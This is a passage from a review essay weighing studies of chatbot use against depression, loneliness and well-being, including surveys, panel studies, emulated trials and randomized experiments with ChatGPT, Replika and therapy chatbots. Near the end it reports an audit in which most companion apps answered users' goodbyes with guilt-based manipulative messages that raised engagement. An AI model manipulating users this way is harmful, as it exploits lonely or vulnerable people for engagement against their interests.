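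They also compared their maps with a large database of earlier brain-imaging studies to see what the regions do. The temporal and amygdala regions matched terms such as "fear" and "happy faces". These matches make the result sound more coherent than it is, because the amygdala would match "fear" regardless of why it was smaller in some students. The matches don't show whether these students were fearful or what they wanted from a chatbot.

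The finding could mean that confiding in a chatbot changes the brain, or that people with a certain kind of brain are more inclined to confide in one. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which weeks of video games changed the volume of some brain regions, so the first explanation is possible. But they lean towards the second for socio-emotional use, and their data support this. The average answer to the question about socio-emotional use was 2.22, where 2 meant "almost never" and 3 meant "rarely". Most of the students compared differed only in whether they had hardly ever used a chatbot this way or never had. Such occasional use seems unlikely to have shrunk the amygdala.

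### Depression and companionship in other samples

A larger survey that also separated the two uses found nearly the same result for depression as Wang and colleagues did. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* surveyed 1,379 students at several Chinese universities, recruited through online advertisements. Students said how often they used chatbots for learning and, separately, for companionship, from "never" to "several times a day". Instead of a single question about depression, they answered the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about how often people have had nine symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, in the past two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 27.

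Depression correlated at 0.170 with companionship use and at 0.023 with use for learning. Unlike Wang and colleagues' figures, these two correlations can be tested against each other. Given the correlation of 0.405 between the two uses, the difference has a *t* of 5.1 and is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a regression of depression on both uses, the coefficient is about 0.19 for companionship and −0.05 for learning. The learning coefficient is close enough to zero that it may not reflect a real association.

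This is the best evidence that the two uses are linked to mental health in different ways. The students were similar to those in Chengdu, but companionship was much more common among them, with an average answer of 4.16 out of 7. Wang and colleagues' question mentioned romance, which must explain some of that gap.

Even the link between depression and using a chatbot for company may partly reflect a belief that the chatbot has a mind. Students who held this belief tended to be more depressed (a correlation of 0.243) and to use the chatbot more for company (0.387). Controlling for the belief reduces the correlation between depression and companionship use from 0.17 to about 0.08. This adjustment may remove too much, though, if depressed students come to see the chatbot as having a mind only after using it for company.

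#### What depressed people talk about with ChatGPT

Surveys rely on people's own accounts of what they do with a chatbot. In Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, the conversations themselves supply that half of the comparison. In spring 2026, 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada handed over their ChatGPT histories and answered a shorter version of the same depression questionnaire. A language model labelled the topics of their 187,093 conversations. The researchers compared the 195 people who had at least moderate symptoms with the other 571:

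| Share of conversations | Fewer symptoms | At least moderate symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| About mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| About problems with other people | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| About loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |

The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often, with 246 conversations per person in the first group and 238 in the second, but they differed in what they talked about and when. Even in the group with more symptoms, about 94% of conversations had nothing to do with mental health. Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify the more depressed people from their language and did little better than guessing. Given one person from each group, their best model would pick the more depressed one 59% of the time.

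People with more symptoms asked for advice more often relative to plain information, and more of their conversations involved seeking support (11.3% against 5.3%). These differences are more telling than how often they discussed mental health, because depressed people can be expected to bring up depression, and a mental-health conversation may only be a request for information, such as the side effects of an antidepressant. The support figures come from a subset in which the researchers deliberately included every conversation about health, so the shares would be lower across all conversations. The labels also come from a language model whose accuracy the researchers didn't validate.

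The three samples give similar results despite their different methods. The difference in mental-health conversations is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16, close to the 0.170 among the Chinese students who answered the longer questionnaire and the 0.186 in Chengdu. In both China and English-speaking countries, people who are more depressed use chatbots more for emotional purposes, whether researchers ask them about it or read their chats. The link accounts for less than 4% of the variation in depression in each sample.

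### Functional uses that go with distress

Poor mental health may also be linked to functional use, in which people use chatbots only to find things out or get things done. Among the students in Chengdu, the functional users were as socially anxious as the others. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a much larger study, of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI health-related questions had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression.

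An increase of 46% in the odds means a smaller increase in risk. If 20% of the young adults who didn't ask AI about health screened positive for depression, 46% higher odds would mean that about 27% of those who did ask screened positive. That is still a sizable difference for what looks like an informational use. The obvious explanation is that people who feel unwell look up what might be wrong with them, and people who worry a lot look up more. A young man who asks whether a racing heart is dangerous wants a fact, but he may also want reassurance that he isn't dying, so some of this apparently functional use may be a search for comfort.

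A survey of students in Guangxi, in southern China, shows how much depends on the task. Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, asked 3,283 students which of eight purposes they used AI for and gave them a ten-question depression scale. How often students used AI made no difference to their symptoms. The purposes did. The published coefficients are hard to compare, because they depend on how many students ticked each purpose, but dividing each one by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who ticked it, gives the difference between those who did and those who didn't:

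| Purpose | Students who ticked it | Difference in depressive symptoms, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 87.0% | −0.26 |
| Translation | 61.0% | −0.12 |
| Chat or emotional companionship | 19.3% | +0.10 |
| Help with writing | 65.6% | +0.13 |
| Programming | 17.4% | +0.15 |

These differences are adjusted for the other purposes, frequency of use, family background and university. Students who used AI for company were slightly more depressed than those who didn't, and the difference was at least as large for students who used it to write or program. Most of these figures have margins of error of roughly 0.1, so the last three rows are indistinguishable. Functional use has no single link with depression, because searching for information is associated with fewer symptoms and getting help with writing is associated with more.

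One possible reason is that depressed students put off essays until the last evening and then have a chatbot write them. Students who never look anything up may have stopped studying altogether, which would help explain the first row. Epistemic and instrumental use may differ here as they were expected to for job insecurity, but translation does not fit the pattern, because it is an instrumental use and goes with fewer symptoms.

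Companionship has a weaker link with depression in this survey than in the others, and the measure probably explains some of the difference. Students could truthfully tick "chat or emotional companionship" whether they had exchanged jokes with a chatbot once or confided in it every night. Researchers can distinguish between these students by asking how often they use a chatbot this way.

Feeling anxious when AI was unavailable was much more strongly associated with depression (coefficient 0.235) than any purpose of use was. After Cao and colleagues accounted for this anxiety and for students' skill and knowledge of AI, the link between depression and companionship use faded, while the links with writing and programming remained. This fits the idea that dependence matters more than the kind of use. But the researchers measured this anxiety with one statement, "When I cannot use AI, I feel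 anxious", and generally anxious students will agree with it more readily than calm ones, whether or not they depend on AI.

### What "personal use" covers

For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 American adults from opt-in internet panels in April and May 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. About 10% used AI at least once a day. People who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, than people who never used it, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and whether they lived in a city. People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher.

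A point on this scale is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the people who used AI most were no worse off than those who used it once a day. The surveys of Chinese students found no significant link between frequency and depression. The studies may disagree because their comparison groups differed. More than half of the Americans had never used AI, whereas Wang and colleagues excluded people who hadn't used it recently, and most of the Guangxi students used it often. Age may matter too, because Perlis and colleagues found the link only among people aged 25 to 64, not among those aged 18 to 24, who are the closest match for the students.

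Participants could also tick personal use, work and school as their reasons for using AI. Personal use was associated with scores 0.31 points higher on the depression scale (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.52), while work and school use had no significant association with depression scores. This difference could suggest that emotional use is the harmful kind.

But 87.1% of daily users ticked "personal use", as did 84% of everyone who had used AI at all. In a survey cited earlier, only 10% of adult chatbot users sought emotional support and 4% sought companionship, so most personal use must be functional, such as planning a holiday or finding out why the dishwasher has stopped. The boxes separate the parts of life in which people use AI, so an office worker who tells a chatbot about her bullying manager might reasonably tick "work".

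The result could reflect a real link between depression and socio-emotional use. If 14% of the personal users sought support or company, and they alone accounted for the difference of 0.31 points, they would have to score about 2.2 points higher than everyone else. That is a third of a standard deviation, which is quite possible. The difference could also come from people asking about their symptoms, as in the Florida study, or from unemployed people, who are more often depressed and have no work to use AI for. Perlis and colleagues adjusted for income but list no adjustment for employment.

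They also did not test whether depression was more strongly linked to personal use than to work or school use. Only 707 people used AI for school, so the margin of error on their coefficient would be at least half a point either way. School use could therefore have had as strong a link as personal use without reaching significance. Work use, with 2,923 people, is a fairer comparison, but the difference between it and personal use still needs its own test.

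The survey makes it less likely that heavy AI users are simply people who spend too much time online, because adding social media use to the model changed nothing. This check is weaker than it sounds. Frequency of AI use and frequency of social media use had a correlation of 0.00 in these data, so controlling for social media use could hardly have altered the result.

### Loneliness among students and older adults

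Among the 1,379 Chinese students, companionship use correlated slightly more strongly with loneliness (0.190) than with depression (0.170). Use for learning correlated with loneliness at 0.092, and the difference between the two uses is again statistically significant (*t* = 3.4). The researchers think that depression makes students lonely and that loneliness leads them to use chatbots for companionship. They estimate that this path accounts for about half the link between depression and companionship use. The link with depression was stronger among women, and the link with loneliness was stronger among men.

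Older adults show the opposite pattern. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 to 89 in Guangzhou, recruited through community health centers. They classed 168 as companionship users, meaning that in the past three months these people had talked to an AI for company, to share their day, to express feelings or to get reassurance. Companionship users scored 1.175 points lower than the others on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, after adjustment for age, income, health, living alone, recent bereavement, confidence with smartphones and other factors.

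The difference is about 0.7 of a standard deviation, far larger than any in the student surveys. It was larger still among people with few friends and relatives to turn to (1.610 points at the lower quartile) and smaller among people with many (0.671 at the upper quartile). This pattern would be expected if chatbots helped most where human company was scarce.

This result could also arise if the loneliest people never took up chatbots. Someone who has withdrawn from other people is unlikely to install an app to chat, and the researchers had no measure of how lonely people were before they started. The comparison group also combined people who used AI only for practical purposes with people who didn't use it at all. The survey therefore can't show whether companionship users were less lonely than functional users, the comparison relevant to the claim about two patterns.

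Among companionship users, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier. The researchers measured dependence by asking whether people relied on the AI to calm down, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, found it hard to stop using it and struggled to manage their feelings without it. Each extra point on this five-point index was associated with 0.752 more points of loneliness, after accounting for how often people used the AI and how many friends and relatives they had. A user about 1.6 points more dependent than average would be roughly as lonely as the people who didn't use AI for company.

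## Whether the kind of use causes the difference

A survey that questions people only once can't show whether confiding in a chatbot made a student depressed or depression led her to confide in it. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use* collects comments on the survey in which Perlis and colleagues found more depression among Americans who use AI daily. The behavioral scientist David Ellis thinks it equally plausible that AI use leads to depression, that depression leads to AI use, or that something unmeasured, such as social isolation, leads to both. The psychologist David Harley mentions an idea from research on older technology, that digital activities displace healthier ones such as seeing friends.

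### Four explanations

Applied to socio-emotional use, these ideas give four explanations of its link with distress. They predict different things over time and in an experiment:

| Explanation | Order of events | If researchers assign people to socio-emotional use at random |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed people seek comfort | Distress rises, then use | No added distress |
| The use worsens distress | Use rises, then distress | More distress |
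| Something else causes both | A divorce, say, then both use and distress | No added distress |
| The use displaces human contact | Use rises, contact falls, then distress rises | More distress, but only if people see less of each other |

Displacement is one way chatbot use could worsen distress, but it can be tested separately because it requires human contact to fall after the use begins and before distress worsens. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a man might turn to a chatbot because he is lonely after his divorce, stop going to the pub because he can talk to the chatbot at home, and end up even lonelier.

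Comfort-seeking is initially the more plausible explanation, because people who want comfort are likely to need it. It could account for the whole difference between the two uses even if chatbots harm no one, since people don't have to be unhappy to want help with a spreadsheet. Lee (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, suggests that distressed people may choose AI because it is always available and doesn't judge them. Lee predicts that companion-like use will be more closely linked to depression and loneliness than instrumental use, particularly when AI replaces human contact instead of adding to it. The prediction is sensible, but both comfort-seeking and displacement would produce this pattern, so confirming it in another one-day survey would do little to show which explanation is right.

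Chris Ferguson, another psychologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks the link may not exist, because depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology. This could explain some of the survey results, but not why Sehgal and colleagues found more support-seeking in depressed people's ChatGPT histories, which don't depend on memory.

Most of the evidence from tracking people over time concerns socio-emotional use. Makridis analyzed Gallup panel data on functional use and job insecurity, but no experiment seems to have assigned employees to use a chatbot for their tasks and then measured how secure they felt in their jobs.

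### Following the same people

A panel study asks the same people the same questions several times. In the simplest analysis, researchers fit two regressions:

later distress = *a* × earlier distress + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier distress

If the use worsens distress, *b* should be above zero, and if distressed people seek comfort from chatbots, *d* should also be above zero. Holding the earlier value of each outcome constant avoids counting a person who was already lonely in January as evidence that chatbots made her lonely by May.

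*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on companionship. Over a year, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of its four surveys, and 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At any one time, 26% to 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes in the previous four months.

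Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. These results support both the comfort-seeking and harm explanations. Results from a broader measure of how connected people felt to others supported only comfort-seeking, because people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more had no significant link with feeling less connected later.

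In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the mismatch to social connection being a more stable part of how people see themselves, which a technology is less likely to shift than a passing feeling of isolation. This may be right, but isolation was measured with a single question, and noise alone can produce the same mismatch. Suppose that chatbot use has no effect on loneliness, that nobody's loneliness changes, and that lonelier people use chatbots more (a correlation of 0.3 before measurement noise). If the loneliness measure has a reliability of 0.5, the first regression gives a *b* of 0.11, because a noisy answer only partly controls for earlier loneliness and the coefficient for chatbot use reflects some of the rest. With a reliability of 0.9, *b* falls to 0.03. A single question would then seem to show harm where a longer scale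 did not.

This problem is much smaller when an analysis compares each person with their own average than when it compares people with one another. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not specified them in advance.

They also counted asking for advice on life decisions as social use, so someone comparing two job offers with a chatbot would be a social user. Surveys four months apart can also miss changes that happen within days or weeks. If a woman turns to a chatbot on Monday after a bad week and feels lonelier by Friday, the next survey will record more use and more loneliness, but not which came first.

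The study provides some evidence against a third factor causing both chatbot use and feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent. People who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more. Slower changes, such as an illness that gets worse over the year, could still cause both.

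#### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for an average of 12 months. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. The study measured how intensely people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves. It measured well-being with a broad scale.

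None of the three predicted well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use (coefficients of −0.03 to −0.04). They did find an indirect path. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to be heavily engaged a year later, and people who were heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being than their first answers would suggest. Zhang and colleagues describe this as evidence that sustained engagement predicts lower well-being. But the second step relates engagement to well-being in the same survey, so the figures would look the same if an unhappy year had led people to talk to their characters more.

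The test of displacement has this weakness too, because the researchers use in-person contact from the second survey only:

| Engagement at the second survey | Link with time spent with people in person | Link with well-being through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

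Lower in-person contact accounts for only between a quarter and a third of each link with well-being, according to Zhang and colleagues' coefficients. This doesn't support their statement that it "mainly explained" the link. The part that runs through in-person contact is statistically significant and the rest isn't, but the rest is more than twice as large.

Lower contact with other people among heavy users also doesn't show that chatbots replaced friends, because some people see few others to begin with and human conversation was declining long before ChatGPT. The Association for Psychological Science reports that, in recordings of more than 2,000 people, the average person spoke 338 fewer words a day each year between 2005 and 2019. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that a person's contact with others falls after their chatbot use rises.

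The better-supported finding from Character.AI is that people who used chatbots more intensely at the start used them more for companionship a year later (0.32), even with earlier companionship use held constant. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in companionship terms rose from 173 to 217. This fits accounts of people who started using a chatbot for something else and kept using it for company. The amount of use may therefore come before the kind of use, which makes the two hard to separate.

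### Imitating a trial with survey data

Researchers who can't run an experiment can try to imitate one with data they already have. They call this target trial emulation, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. They write down the trial they would like to run: who could join, what each group would do, when the trial would start, what the outcome would be and how they would analyze it.
2. They pick out the people in the data who would have qualified, and fix a starting point for everyone, called time zero.
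3. They sort these people by what they were doing at time zero, as if someone had assigned them to it.
4. They adjust for differences between the groups that already existed at time zero.
5. They compare the groups' outcomes at follow-up.

*The risk associated with ultra-processed food intake on depressive symptoms*, for example, compares people over 70 who ate at least four servings of ultra-processed food a day with those who ate less, as if they were the two arms of a trial. As an extra check, it excludes people who were depressed or taking antidepressants at the start of follow-up.

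The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which stands in for the coin toss. One common method is weighting. If 40 of 100 younger adults and 10 of 100 older adults use AI often, each younger frequent user gets a weight of 100/40, or 2.5, and each older one gets a weight of 100/10, or 10. The two ages then count equally among frequent users, as they would if a coin toss had chosen who used AI often. But weighting only works for differences that someone measured, while a coin toss also balances unmeasured ones.

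*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three waves of a survey of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 people at the start, 2,862 used generative AI at least several times a week and were treated as the group "assigned" to frequent use. By the follow-up, the change in their scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire was 0.18 points lower than other people's, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59. This small difference favors the frequent users, but chance could easily account for it.

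In their one-day survey, Perlis and colleagues had found that daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI. The emulated trial compares different groups, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but its entire interval is below 1.08. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, quotes their conclusion that the earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding", meaning that other differences between users and non-users produced them. For AI use in general, this is reasonable evidence that comfort-seeking or a third factor explains more of the link than harm does.

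However, only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for the study's follow-up, including about 470 frequent users if they were as likely to return as everyone else. If the frequent users who became depressed stopped answering surveys, the researchers would have found no harm even if there was some. Weighting can't correct for this unless the people who dropped out were already measurably different at the start from those who stayed.

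The frequent users had also been using AI before time zero, some perhaps for a year or more. If AI had made them depressed in the first few months of use, they would have started the emulated trial with high depression scores and shown about zero change. A trial that enrolled people when they first used a chatbot would avoid this problem. The data also end in January 2025, so they provide little evidence about people who have since spent a year or two with newer and more lifelike chatbots.

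The most serious problem for the claim about two patterns is that Perlis and colleagues defined the groups by frequency of use. They aimed to study AI use at work, at school and in private life, but their main result is one figure for all three. Even a separate figure for private use would mostly describe functional use, as in their one-day survey. Suppose that 14% of the frequent users sought support or company, as in the survey of chatbot users mentioned earlier, and that AI had no effect on anyone else. An average effect of 0.59 points, the top of the interval, would then mean an effect of 4.2 points for those 14%, or about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The emulated trial therefore does not rule out a large harm to socio-emotional users.

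Perlis and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to search for groups of people who were affected differently, and found none (*p* = 0.81). But a causal forest can only divide people by their recorded characteristics, and a measure of frequency doesn't record whether someone talked to a chatbot about personal problems or practical tasks.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

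The nearest anyone has come to assigning the kind of use at random is the 28-day trial that formed part of Phang and colleagues' project. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe it in full. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also to one of three kinds of conversation:

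- personal, with a daily prompt to talk about something in their own life
- non-personal, with a daily prompt on an impersonal topic
- open-ended, with no set topic

The MIT Media Lab says that the trial was pre-registered, so the researchers had filed their plans before they saw the results.

#### What the assignment did

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who held personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those with no set topic, but tended to be a little less emotionally dependent. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

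The revised result is safer to rely on. Comparing each voice with text, and each set of prompts with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes makes 16 tests. Even if nothing had any effect, chance would produce nearly one "significant" difference on average. An analysis of the messages found that the assignment changed how people and the chatbot talked to each other, so the null result isn't due to everyone ignoring the prompts.

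The trial was large enough for its null result to be informative. With about 327 people in each kind of conversation, the difference between two kinds has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, and adjusting for participants' starting levels makes it smaller. In the survey of 1,379 Chinese students, the correlation of 0.190 between companionship use and loneliness means that the half who used chatbots more for company were about 0.3 standard deviations lonelier than the other half. If personal conversation had caused a gap that large within the month, the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

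The experiment could have missed an effect that develops more slowly or requires more than a few minutes of chatbot use a day. It also assigned people a topic to discuss, not a motive for using the chatbot, so it can't show what happens to people who choose to seek company from one. Researchers can't assign people to be lonely, but they could recruit people who already want a chatbot companion, give half of them one straight away and ask the rest to wait.

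Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether talking to a chatbot for a month is better or worse than not talking to one.

#### What the time spent shows

Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on the outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. This finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because nobody assigned the amount of use. All four explanations therefore apply to it. For example, participants who were already lonely may have talked for longer.

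Adjusting for time spent can also bias the randomized comparison. As described earlier, Phang and colleagues reported less problematic use among people given personal prompts once they adjusted for time spent. But the prompts may themselves affect how long people stay. If personal questions bore contented people, who log off early, while lonely people keep talking, the long conversations in the personal group will come mostly from lonely people. Comparing these with equally long open-ended conversations would make the personal prompts look harmful, even if they had no effect on anyone's loneliness. If instead lonely people left early and contented people stayed, the prompts would look beneficial. Only a comparison of whole groups, regardless of how long each person talked, keeps the advantage of random assignment.

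### Experiments with companions

Other trials do include a group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

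People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, and Guingrich and Graziano think this may be cause for concern. But they measured impact by how far each answer was from neutral, so someone who said Replika had greatly helped a relationship would get the same score as someone who said it had greatly harmed one. This part of the study is also correlational, because the researchers didn't assign people to see Replika as humanlike.

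*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also tested whether the companion was habit-forming, by checking which participants were still using the companion or the word games four weeks later. It reports that the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that company from a chatbot is compulsive in itself. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, because these participants had signed up for a paid study and could have been given the word games instead.

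In an experiment by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), people who actively used conversational AI became more attached to it and felt more emotionally supported by it than a comparison group, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. This suggests that regular use can create at least a mild bond, but not whether that bond is harmful.

#### A chatbot against a stranger

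In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry each day for two weeks. Li and colleagues had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and show care.

Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who texted the chatbot Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that their mood did improve straight after a chat. Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the difference. The students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a person, and Li's team suspects that giving support matters as well as getting it. A third of the human pairs swapped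 contact details to stay in touch. The pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started, which may have given them an advantage. Few of the students were very lonely at the start.

This trial helps to explain how displacement could work. Sam did no harm compared with a journal, but a new student who spends her evenings with Sam instead of texting someone from her course would miss the drop in loneliness that the other group had. In most of these experiments, people add a few minutes with a chatbot to their usual lives, so they have little reason to see anyone less. The experiments could therefore all find no harm even if displacement occurs among people who spend three hours a night with a companion chatbot.

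Using a chatbot can also increase human contact. In another experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them used AI to prepare for it, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Rehearsing a difficult conversation was one of the cases that didn't fit neatly into either functional or socio-emotional use.

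### Therapy chatbots

Evidence from a chatbot built for talking about mental health suggests that telling a chatbot about one's feelings is not harmful in itself. Perlis and colleagues, quoted by the Indian news site South First, cite a randomized trial (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) that "showed benefits" from a chatbot whose language model had been trained specifically to discuss mental health symptoms. Because such a trial assigns the chatbot at random, comfort-seeking can't explain the result.

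Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Ash, a therapy chatbot, in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. Over four weeks, 1,284 new users became slightly more satisfied with their lives (from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10) and with their relationships, and slept better. They also left home on more days of the week (5.10, up from 4.83), the opposite of what displacement predicts.

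This is much weaker evidence than a trial, because the study had no comparison group. People tend to download a mental-health app when they feel bad, and many would feel better a month later without it. The study also includes only people who answered both questionnaires, and three of its four authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

Ash users who were active on more days had slightly better scores at week four, after adjusting for their starting scores. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, ChatGPT users who spent more time with the chatbot had worse scores. Ash may be better for people, but the correlations could also differ in this way without either product having any effect, because users who feel that a therapy app is helping have a reason to keep using it, and those who don't will probably stop.

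There are good reasons not to extend the results for therapy chatbots to ChatGPT or Replika. According to Van Swearingen and colleagues, developers of a purpose-built system train the underlying model on mental health concerns, add safeguards and tests specific to those concerns, and reward the model during training for improving people's health as well as, or instead of, keeping them satisfied. Diel and colleagues add that studies of chatbots as clinical tools typically include supervision by clinicians or other protections, while most of the reported harms come from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. The users may also differ, since someone who enrolls in a trial to treat depression has a goal and an end date, unlike someone who chats with a virtual girlfriend.

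Some companion apps are designed with nearly the opposite aim. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, and these tactics significantly increased engagement. A man could talk about the same breakup to one of these apps and to a therapy chatbot, and both conversations would count as socio-emotional use. If the companion app keeps him up until three in the morning and the therapy chatbot suggests that he call his sister, any difference in how he feels a month later would be due to how the companies designed them.
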